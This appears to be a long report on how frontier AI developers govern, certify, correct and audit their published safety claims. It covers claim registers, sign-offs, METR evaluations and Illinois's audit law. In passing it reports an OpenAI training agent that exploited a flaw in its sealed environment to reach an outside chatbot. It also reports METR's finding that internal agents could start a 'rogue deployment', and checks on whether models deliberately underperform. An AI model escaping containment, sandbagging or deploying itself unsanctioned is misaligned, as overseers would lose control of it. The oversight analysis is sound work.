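Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts assess the risks and draft its risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, review the draft and the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

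Sending the criticism with the draft is good, because an approver who sees only finished text can't tell what anyone doubted. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might spot a mistake. But the policy sets out these steps for risk reports, which appear every three to six months, and not for the system card that comes with each model. It also doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2.

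Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28 to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion.

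OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

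OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed environments, use by its own staff, and release to the public (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on safety cases. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels could not go on general release until a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework gave three internal councils as examples but did not specify which would make the final decision. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

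All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kodama and Chen write that the code requires companies to let staff challenge risk decisions and to give risk teams adequate resources, independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly. Incentives are easy to overlook, but they matter because an evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason not to recheck a reassuring result.

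Written commitments were thin when outsiders last scored them in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%, while a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median for having an executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. The scores predate most of the documents described above, and they measure what companies wrote, which may be more or less than what they did.

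Even the newer arrangements might not have helped the hypothetical developer, because a committee could have spent a day discussing whether a score of 31% justified release without anyone asking whether the score was correct.

### A register of claims

A developer could start with a register that lists each factual sentence about catastrophic risk, the evidence for it and the person who answers for it. For the hypothetical system card, three of the entries might look like this:

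| Sentence | Evidence | Depends on | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 31% on our 200-question test." | Test log, model version, settings | Scoring software, question set | Engineer who ran the test |
| "The model is below our biological-weapons threshold." | The score, the framework's 50% threshold, the elicitation record | The sentence about the score | Head of evaluations |
| "Our current safeguards are suitable for this model." | Safeguard tests, the framework's requirements | The sentence about the threshold | Head of safeguards |

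The engineer who logged the anomaly was complaining about the scoring software and may not have known that the system card relied on it. With the register's "Depends on" column, anyone could have looked up the software and found that a fault in it put all three sentences in doubt.

The register addresses the problem in the substantiation cases, where Rogers and others lost because they made claims before gathering evidence for them. SB 53 has no separate substantiation rule, but a dated entry would be direct proof that a statement had a reasonable basis when the developer made it. If a cell is blank, the writers know to cut or weaken the sentence.

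The register needs to cover only the claims about dangerous capabilities, thresholds, safeguards, monitoring and compliance with the framework, since documenting every sentence in a long system card would waste time. Documenting 150 such claims at 15 minutes each would take 37.5 hours, or about a week for one person. The register should also include opinions, because under *Omnicare* a company is answerable for the facts they contain.

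Executives could then draw on the same entries for interviews and blog posts. California's case against OpenAI is about general assurances of monitoring and secure testing, which are the claims most likely to go unchecked if the process is designed only for system cards.

### Who signs, and for what?

The people who ran a test should confirm in writing what they did. Such a sub-certification could read: "I ran this version on May 2. A biologist regraded 20 of the answers that the software had rejected and agreed with it on all 20. I searched the issue log on May 6 and found the two open entries listed below." An executive can rely on this much more safely than on "I am not aware of any problems", because it describes work that she could ask to see.

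Each signatory should check something that earlier signatories did not, since a manager who signs only because the person below them signed adds no further check. For example, the head of evaluations could compare the score with those of earlier and rival models, and the executive who approves the card could read the open entries herself and pick a few claims to trace back to the logs.

Signatories also need to be able to list exceptions when they sign, just as New York's cybersecurity rules let a company admit that it did not comply. Otherwise an engineer with a doubt has to either hide it or block the launch. Executives may use these certificates to shift blame onto their subordinates. If a company punishes engineers for listing exceptions, they will soon stop listing them, and a court would have good reason to distrust the certificates.

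Someone outside the launch team should then review the document and have the power to keep a sentence out of it. The reviewer's pay and promotion should not depend on the release date. The chief executive could overrule the reviewer, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. The courts in *Sault Ste. Marie* and *Tesco* looked for a real system of supervision, and Boeing's press release shows why that system has to cover the company's leaders.

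Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule quite like this. OpenAI's management can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and Anthropic's officer shares the decision with the chief executive. These arrangements may be sensible for release decisions, which involve weighing risks against benefits. A chief executive has less need for the final say on a factual statement, such as what a model scored, because its accuracy doesn't depend on commercial judgement.

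Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report. An AI reviewer is a useful extra check because it could compare every figure in a 200-page document with the logs in minutes. A court would probably not treat the developer's own model as an independent reviewer, especially when the report is about whether that model can be trusted.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

After the last edit and before publication, the reviewer should search the company's logs for open entries about anything the register cites. For each, the reviewer can record why it doesn't matter, disclose it, or hold back the sentence it affects. The person who approves the card should see the list itself. If an editor later changes a number, as OpenAI did with Astra's hallucination rate, the change should reopen its entry.

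The red-flag cases are the reason for this check. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses an anomaly, the developer can at least rely on the SolarWinds ruling, because the mistake happened within a working system.

Anomalies need deadlines that start when someone logs them, because a search on the last day comes too late to fix much. In the hypothetical case, the developer had eight calendar days, which normally include at least five working days. A named person could acknowledge the entry on the first working day. On the second, a biologist could regrade 20 rejected answers and would almost certainly find the fault. Regrading the rest would give the developer the true score by about the end of the fifth. If nobody acts by a deadline, the entry should go to the reviewer automatically, and the affected claim should stay on hold until someone answers.

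OpenAI moved much faster in a different kind of case. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in its sealed environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. Scoring anomalies rarely need a response within minutes, but OpenAI took far longer to decide than to notice the problem, which suggests that a deadline should cover the decision as well as the acknowledgement.

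Staff also need a way to raise warnings without going through someone who might suppress them. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report possible breaches of it anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member receives it. A similar channel for doubts about published claims would help a developer show that it had reasonable routines for passing on information, whichever rule of attribution a court adopted.

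### Making words mean the same thing everywhere

Developers often describe the same risks in different terms to the public, investors and regulators. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its scaling policy and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define the term differently. One also ranks dangers in tiers from 1 to 3, while the other uses the labels High and Critical. A reader could easily apply a reassurance from one document to a danger that only the other covers.

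The ruling on Cruise's "Level 4" claim shows that a court may hold a company to the defined meaning of a term it has used loosely. Pao and colleagues recommend a single map of vocabulary and incident types for all of a company's disclosures. Because the laws define the same terms differently, the map can list each definition and where it applies, and each document can then state which definition it uses.

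How a developer classifies an incident determines who hears about it. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had put the Hugging Face breach through its ordinary security process, with prompt public disclosure, but had treated its models' activity on a wiki as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already documented. That classification may have been fair. But if staff can classify an event as a known type of problem, they can also keep it out of the process that would have led someone to check the company's public claims against it.

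Pao and colleagues also advise companies to search their statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools. A spokesperson who shortened this to "we monitor all use of our models" would make it false.

Careful drafting doesn't remove every ambiguity. Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for AI research in April after readers found it unclear. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Someone who had not worked on the policy might have caught this before publication.

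### A frozen record

When it publishes a safety statement, the developer should save a dated, read-only copy of the text, the register, the test logs, the certificates and the list of open issues. SB 53's exception depends on what was reasonable when the developer made the statement, and the developer may have to prove that its statement met that standard. Without this copy, staff would have to reconstruct their reasons from memory after learning about the fault.

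Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping records. The EU code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for that long, which is also longer than California's four-year limit for bringing a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists failing to keep records under a legal hold, and using unapproved communication channels, as misconduct that staff should report. But a legal hold normally begins only when a company expects a lawsuit or investigation, and by then the company may have deleted the logs of a test it ran a year earlier.

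A developer that routinely deletes these records loses its best evidence of care, and missing logs did not help Alphabet in the Google+ case. A company's lawyers might still object to keeping the records, because an unanswered warning in them would help its opponents. Records of biological-weapons tests need restricted access, because the transcripts may themselves be dangerous.

### When must a developer correct a statement?

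SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct an old system card, so the closest guidance comes from securities law. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit said that a company must correct a past statement within a reasonable time if it believed the statement when making it but later learns that it was false at the time. The court refused to add a general duty to update statements that later events had made inaccurate, though some other appeals courts have been more willing to accept one.

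By analogy, the hypothetical developer should correct its 31% score, which was wrong from the start. Anthropic's description of how Claude Fable 5 altered some users' queries was accurate until the company changed the practice, so only a duty to update would require Anthropic to revise it. The difference matters less to readers, who may rely on either document, so a careful developer would fix both.

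Existing commitments allow rather slow updates. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Anthropic generally discloses noteworthy departures from its described safeguards in the next risk report, which could be up to six months away. A six-month wait is acceptable for a minor change in practice, but far too long for a wrong claim about a weapons threshold.

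A better rule would have two stages. When staff have serious grounds to doubt an important claim, the developer should stop repeating it and mark it as under review, within a day if possible. Once staff confirm the error, the developer should publish the correct figure with an explanation, tell any regulator that received the wrong one, and leave the old version available. It should also check what else depended on the figure. If the true score is 58%, strengthening the model's safeguards is more urgent than rewording its system card.

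Commercial staff should not be able to block a correction on their own. OpenAI's policy on disclosing incidents could be a model. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Anthropic has reported its own shortcomings in a way that other companies could copy, with one reservation. In an October 2024 entry on the policy page, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and it judged the risk to be minimal. To address the lateness, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not rush. That reason is plausible, but a company that relaxes each rule it breaks will improve its compliance record without changing its conduct.

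### Three versions of the hypothetical developer

Suppose first that the developer has no system. Engineers log anomalies, but nobody is assigned to read them, and executives approve the system card based on the recorded score. Everyone is honest, so the developer can probably show good faith. It would probably fail on reasonableness, because the possible harm was grave, the check would have taken little effort and someone had noticed a warning sign. Its best defense is the literal argument that "below the threshold" was a reasonable conclusion from a recorded 31%. A court could accept that, particularly if it placed the burden of proof on the Attorney General.

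If a developer's rules require a regraded sample and a search for open issues, but staff routinely skip both to meet release dates and sign the forms anyway, the developer is in a worse position than one with no rules. Its manual proves that it knew about the risk and had thought of the precautions. Its good faith is also doubtful, because the people who signed knew that nobody had done the checks. If the developer described the checks in its framework, it may also have violated that framework, and the exception does not cover that violation.

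In the third version, the system normally works. Staff clear anomalies on time, and reviewers have held back claims before. But one evaluation manager, anxious to protect the launch date, marks the engineer's entry as resolved without investigating it and falsely certifies that a biologist regraded 20 answers. For every release, the reviewer checks a random sample of certificates against the underlying records, but this one is not in the sample.

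This developer would probably qualify for the exception. It resembles the coal merchant whose driver defied instructions that the company was enforcing. The weak point is good faith, because the manager lied. California's ordinary agency rules might attribute that dishonesty to the company, and the usual exception for agents who act against their employer may not help, since the manager was trying to get the product out on time. The developer could answer that the manager lied about a check but did not know that the score was false. A court might also question the developer's sampling and expect the reviewer to trace the certificate for the threshold claim every time, because that claim was the most important one in the card.

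| Version of the developer | Good faith | Reasonable | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | Probably | Probably not | Fails | Fairly high |
| Written system, ignored | Doubtful | No | Fails | High |
| Working system, evaded by one manager | Probably, if a court looks at those who approved the card | Probably | Qualifies | Moderate |

The third prediction is the least certain because it depends on whose honesty counts, which the statute doesn't specify. It also depends on how senior the person who lied was. If the chief executive had falsified the certificate, the developer would almost certainly fail.

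### Could the controls become cosmetic?

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct, and that companies may adopt them largely as window dressing that lowers their liability. The objection applies strongly here, because a register can fill up with links that nobody opens and a certificate can become a box to tick before a launch, like the entries in the Tesco manager's record book.

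About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main steps in its policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that the right people approved a report, but it isn't designed to find a wrong number in it.

A company can test its controls by planting errors in drafts. One person could secretly change ten figures, keep a sealed list of the changes and restore the correct figures before publication. If reviewers usually miss half of such errors, the chance that they would find all ten is about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). Finding all ten would be good evidence that they are reading closely, at least for errors of that type. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the company should model them on past mistakes, such as a mislabelled chart or a score from the wrong version.

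If the controls work, a year of releases should also leave a record of some certificates with exceptions, some weakened sentences and an occasional delay. If 500 certificates contain no exceptions, either the evaluations found remarkably few problems or people have stopped reporting them. In its guidance on corporate compliance, the US Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, properly resourced and effective in practice, and a court could ask an AI developer the same questions.

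These controls can't stop a determined company from staging the evidence. But SB 53 protects reasonable statements rather than rewarding companies simply for having a compliance programme, so a court can ask who checked the disputed sentence, when, and what they found.

### Is there time before a release?

Developers choose their own release dates, and recent events show they can move them. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated the agent's internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had earlier put its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive announced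 a pause in the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could keep up with development.

Those pauses make it harder to argue that competition rules out a delay of a few days, but they were responses to serious dangers and do not prove that any company would delay a launch over an odd log entry. Most of the checking can run alongside other work, so it need not delay the launch. The EU code already recommends that evaluation teams have at least 20 business days with a model before release, and the timetable above for resolving an anomaly takes five.

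If time does run out, the developer can assume the worse answer. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. The hypothetical developer could have released its model with the stronger safeguards and removed them later if further checks confirmed the score. Some customers would have found the model less useful for a while, but the system card would not have contained a false reassurance.

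The law sets the deadline for incident reports. A developer with 72 hours to report, or 24 hours when lives are in danger, can't complete a full register. It can still name one person to answer for the facts, separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, and label the report as preliminary.

### What can a smaller developer afford?

A smaller developer faces no civil penalty under SB 53 but still has reasons to take care. The law's ban on misleading statements and California's consumer laws still apply to it, and the EU's rules for the most capable models depend on computing power, not revenue. Anthropic recommends that whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

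The basic controls are cheap. Suppose a start-up makes 40 claims about catastrophic risk. Entering them in the register at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, and regrading 20 answers takes three hours and 20 minutes. At $300 an hour, the total is $4,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The register can be a spreadsheet, and the frozen record can be a folder that nobody can edit.

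Independent review is harder in a company of 15 people, where everyone may have worked on the launch. A director or adviser who did not could review the few claims that decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, and the company could say in its system card that the review was limited. The court that convicted Boots accepted that a village shop might reasonably do less than a national chain. But that case was about pencils, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because its developer is small. A start-up could reasonably do less on the rest of its system card, but it should check those claims as carefully as a large company would.

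## How far may a developer rely on outside evaluators and auditors?

An outside review helps to show reasonable care only for the things the reviewer examined. An expert hired to read the hypothetical developer's draft system card could have agreed that 31% was below the 50% threshold without opening the scoring software, whereas an expert who marked the answers again would have found the fault. Most outside work on frontier models falls between these two, and the developer usually decides how much the outsider sees.

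### Tests, reviews and audits

To test a model, an evaluator gives it tasks and records what it does. A reviewer reads the developer's own report and asks whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. An auditor checks how the company works by tracing its claims to logs, reading records of decisions and interviewing staff.

| | Usual access | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
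|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a model | One or more versions of the model, often without its internals | Whether a version showed an ability under stated conditions | Abilities that better elicitation would bring out |
| Review of a report | The report, sometimes unredacted, and answers from staff | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence supplied | Evidence that is wrong or missing |
| Audit of practices | Logs, decision records, staff and sometimes models | Whether the company followed its procedures in the cases sampled | Procedures that staff follow but that do not work |

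Outside testers face the same difficulty as developers in getting a model to show everything it can do. OpenAI advises that a standard test set-up is suitable for comparing systems but can understate a model's abilities.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) looked at outside assessments up to December 2025. They found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and that developers sometimes did not name their evaluators. They do not count a company's internal audit team as independent, and they want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the company they audit.

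They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A tester might approve a well-guarded public model while staff use a more capable one with fewer safeguards. Or the company might give the approved model a new tool a week later, so the finding no longer applies to what customers are using.

### The January 2026 auditing proposal

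Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit rules out. The levels range from one where the auditor mostly trusts the company to one where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could catch | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Now |
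| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

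They very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They believed the best existing work had reached only level 1, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

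The dates were guesses that depended on investment, and several people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that might carry out such audits. The levels are still useful because an auditor who uses them must state which facts came from the company and which the auditor checked.

A level 1 auditor might have caught the hypothetical scoring fault by writing new biology questions and finding that the model answered more than half correctly. A level 2 auditor would rerun some of the developer's own tests, but rerunning this one with the developer's scoring software would have produced about 31% again. The developer should therefore ask its auditor to mark a sample of answers independently.

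### Taking the developer's word

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But only the developer can see some of the facts that affect such a conclusion, such as how it trained the model. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

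Sato, who works at METR, said in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some other details about it, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers could learn that OpenAI had given assurances, but because of the redactions they could not compare the exact wording with later events.

Financial auditors also collect written assurances from their clients, and the practice is acceptable. A signed answer is better than a remark in a meeting because someone has to take responsibility for it. But a developer cannot treat the evaluator's report as independent support for a fact the evaluator learned only from the developer. A false answer might also violate SB 53 directly, since the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements. No court appears to have considered that argument.

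METR has since obtained more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and had no right to veto it.

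METR discloses several limits of the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers influenced these choices.

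METR depends on developers more for access than for money. It is funded by donations, and *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free usage. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed there, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased American model has to stay on good terms with its developer.

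### Checking a model without exposing it

Developers do not want to hand over a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and evaluators do not want to reveal their test questions. A secure enclave can protect both. It is a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

The developer and evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The chip then produces a signed record, called an attestation, showing that only this program is running inside the enclave. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small models that were not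 in commercial use.

An enclave proves that the agreed program ran, but not that the program was correct. If the hypothetical scoring software had run inside one, the chip would still have certified the wrong score of 31%. If only the score were released, the evaluator also couldn't read the answers and notice any that were wrongly rejected. It would be better to release a random sample of answers as well, for a biologist with the right clearance to mark.

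The evaluator must also know that the tested model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the tested and deployed models' outputs. To find models that a company has not mentioned, an auditor could check how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter and its declared projects account for 92, the auditor would ask about the other eight. Some chips might have been idle, so the gap would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a hidden model. At the highest level of assurance, auditors would also take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

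Seth and Sankarapu want developers to extend their voluntary arrangements by letting evaluators examine a model's internal activity and compare it before and after training. They cite a blind contest in which teams with tools to read a model's internals did much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. Enclaves could make such access easier to grant, though nobody appears to have shown this with a full-sized frontier model.

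### When does outside review show reasonable care?

No court appears to have ruled on how far an AI developer may rely on outside evaluators and auditors. A court might ask, as in the British product cases, whether the developer had checked the information the outsider supplied. Securities law also lets signatories rely on named experts, but an evaluator who never agreed to vouch for a system card is unlike those experts.

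How far a developer may rely on an outside evaluation depends mostly on its scope. A test of a model's cyber skills doesn't support a claim about biological weapons, and a test of an early version may not support a claim about the released one. The reviewer also needs the developer's list of unresolved problems, including the engineer's entry about the scoring anomaly.

A developer that commissions several reviews can mislead readers by publishing only the most favourable one. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding. A single reviewer has a 20% chance of missing it. If five reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the developer could publish only that reviewer's report. A careful developer would therefore disclose every review it commissioned for a claim, including any that ended early. It should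 also agree with reviewers in advance that neither payment nor future access depends on the result, although a reviewer may still worry about losing the next contract.

An outside review needs to allow time for the reviewers to work and for the developer to respond. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and dated its published evaluation August 7. Six days may be enough to correct a sentence, but adding new safeguards in response to a finding would have meant delaying the release. A developer that had already ruled out a delay would struggle to present the review as a real check.

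A redacted review can still be useful if the reviewer can tell readers whether the redactions matter. At the top of its 2026 report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This relies on METR's judgement, but it is more useful than a developer's assurance about its own redactions. The reviewer should also be free to publish adverse findings, because if the developer can veto them, a favourable report may show only that the developer had no reason to do so.

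### Overstated endorsements and ignored warnings

Brundage and colleagues give an example of what a level 1 auditor might conclude after three weeks: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A marketing team could easily turn this into "independent auditors confirmed that our model cannot assist cyberattacks". The new sentence drops the time limit and the words "reliably" and "novel", and it presents a failure to find evidence of a capability as proof that the model lacks it.

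The developer would struggle to defend that sentence as reasonable under SB 53, because it could have quoted the auditor's actual words. Consumer law is similar. Under the FTC's guides on endorsements, an advertiser must not distort an endorser's opinion by rewording it, and must disclose unexpected connections that would affect how much readers trust the endorsement. The simplest precaution is to let the evaluator check every sentence that describes its work. Such a check might have spared Anthropic from having to correct its account of an outside group's findings in the Mythos Preview card.

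Ignoring a reviewer's warning is worse for a developer than having no review. Suppose an outside tester had told the hypothetical developer's chief executive that the model answered about 60% of some similar questions correctly. The company could no longer say that its leaders had no reason to doubt the 31% score. It would have to find out why the two scores differed, though it would not have to accept the tester's figure, since the new questions might have been easier. If it still could not explain the difference by release day, it could disclose the disagreement or apply the stronger safeguards. Publishing only the 31% score could look dishonest as well as careless.

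### Which laws now require audits?

Illinois is still the only state whose AI law requires annual outside audits, starting in 2028. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0. Levi and colleagues note that the state enacted it even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer may choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The lead auditor signs a report that describes any material failures to comply and assesses the developer's internal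 controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit covers compliance with a whole section of the act, which contains the ban on misleading safety statements as well as the rules on frameworks. Read literally, this requires an auditor to consider whether the developer's safety statements were accurate and, if not, whether the good-faith exception covers them. The act does not specify how many statements the auditor should check or how closely.

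DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. DLA Piper also describes two measures that do not yet require audits. Under a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, the government would license private bodies to audit large developers. A new Virginia law orders a study of a similar system.

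The Illinois rules may still change. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reports that technology lobbyists consider parts of the law uncertain and plan to seek amendments before it takes effect.

### Should audits be mandatory?

Supporters argue that the public should not have to trust developers to assess their own work. In a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition says the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Cooley (2026) sees a wider move from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work, as in the EU's rules for online platforms.

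Brundage and colleagues add that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for scrutiny while a careless rival can make the same claims for less. They also note that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, did not require approval of new drugs before sale until after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. METR's account of its 2026 exercise supports their case, because an evaluator with a legal right to the evidence would have less need to let companies withdraw without the public being told.

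Cost is the weakest objection to audits for the companies the Illinois law covers. Each has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue. Staff time would add to this, and continuous auditing would cost several times as much, but neither seems likely to stop a large developer from operating. The same expense could be a serious burden for a start-up, which is a good reason for the revenue threshold.

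Confidentiality is a more serious concern. An auditor who works for several developers could leak one company's methods to another, and a stolen model could be dangerous as well as valuable. The evaluator METR (2026) already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Such rules reduce these risks but don't eliminate them, so auditors should receive only the access they need to support their conclusions.

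The shortage of qualified auditors is the strongest practical objection. One audit may need experts in biology, computer security, machine learning and corporate governance, and many people with the right AI experience own shares in the companies they would examine. Illinois requires auditors to list their staff's conflicts of interest but does not clearly disqualify individuals who own shares in the developer. It also has no licensing system or body that inspects the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an inspection body modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and suggest that specialist firms work together under one lead auditor. Shared tools could also help. METR (2026) has released its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and the intended users include at least one government unit.

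If a state requires audits before enough people can do them well, it may get reports that reassure the public without finding much. Enron's auditor approved its accounts before the company collapsed. The standard auditors apply can also be too low. Illinois audits check whether companies meet their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

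These problems are better arguments for supervising auditors and starting with limited audits than for leaving the decision to developers. They also mean a clean annual audit should not settle whether a particular safety statement was reasonable. An auditor who checked 20 of a developer's 150 claims about catastrophic risk at random would have only a 13% chance of including the false 31% score. An auditor who started with the claims used to decide a model's safeguards would almost certainly have checked it.
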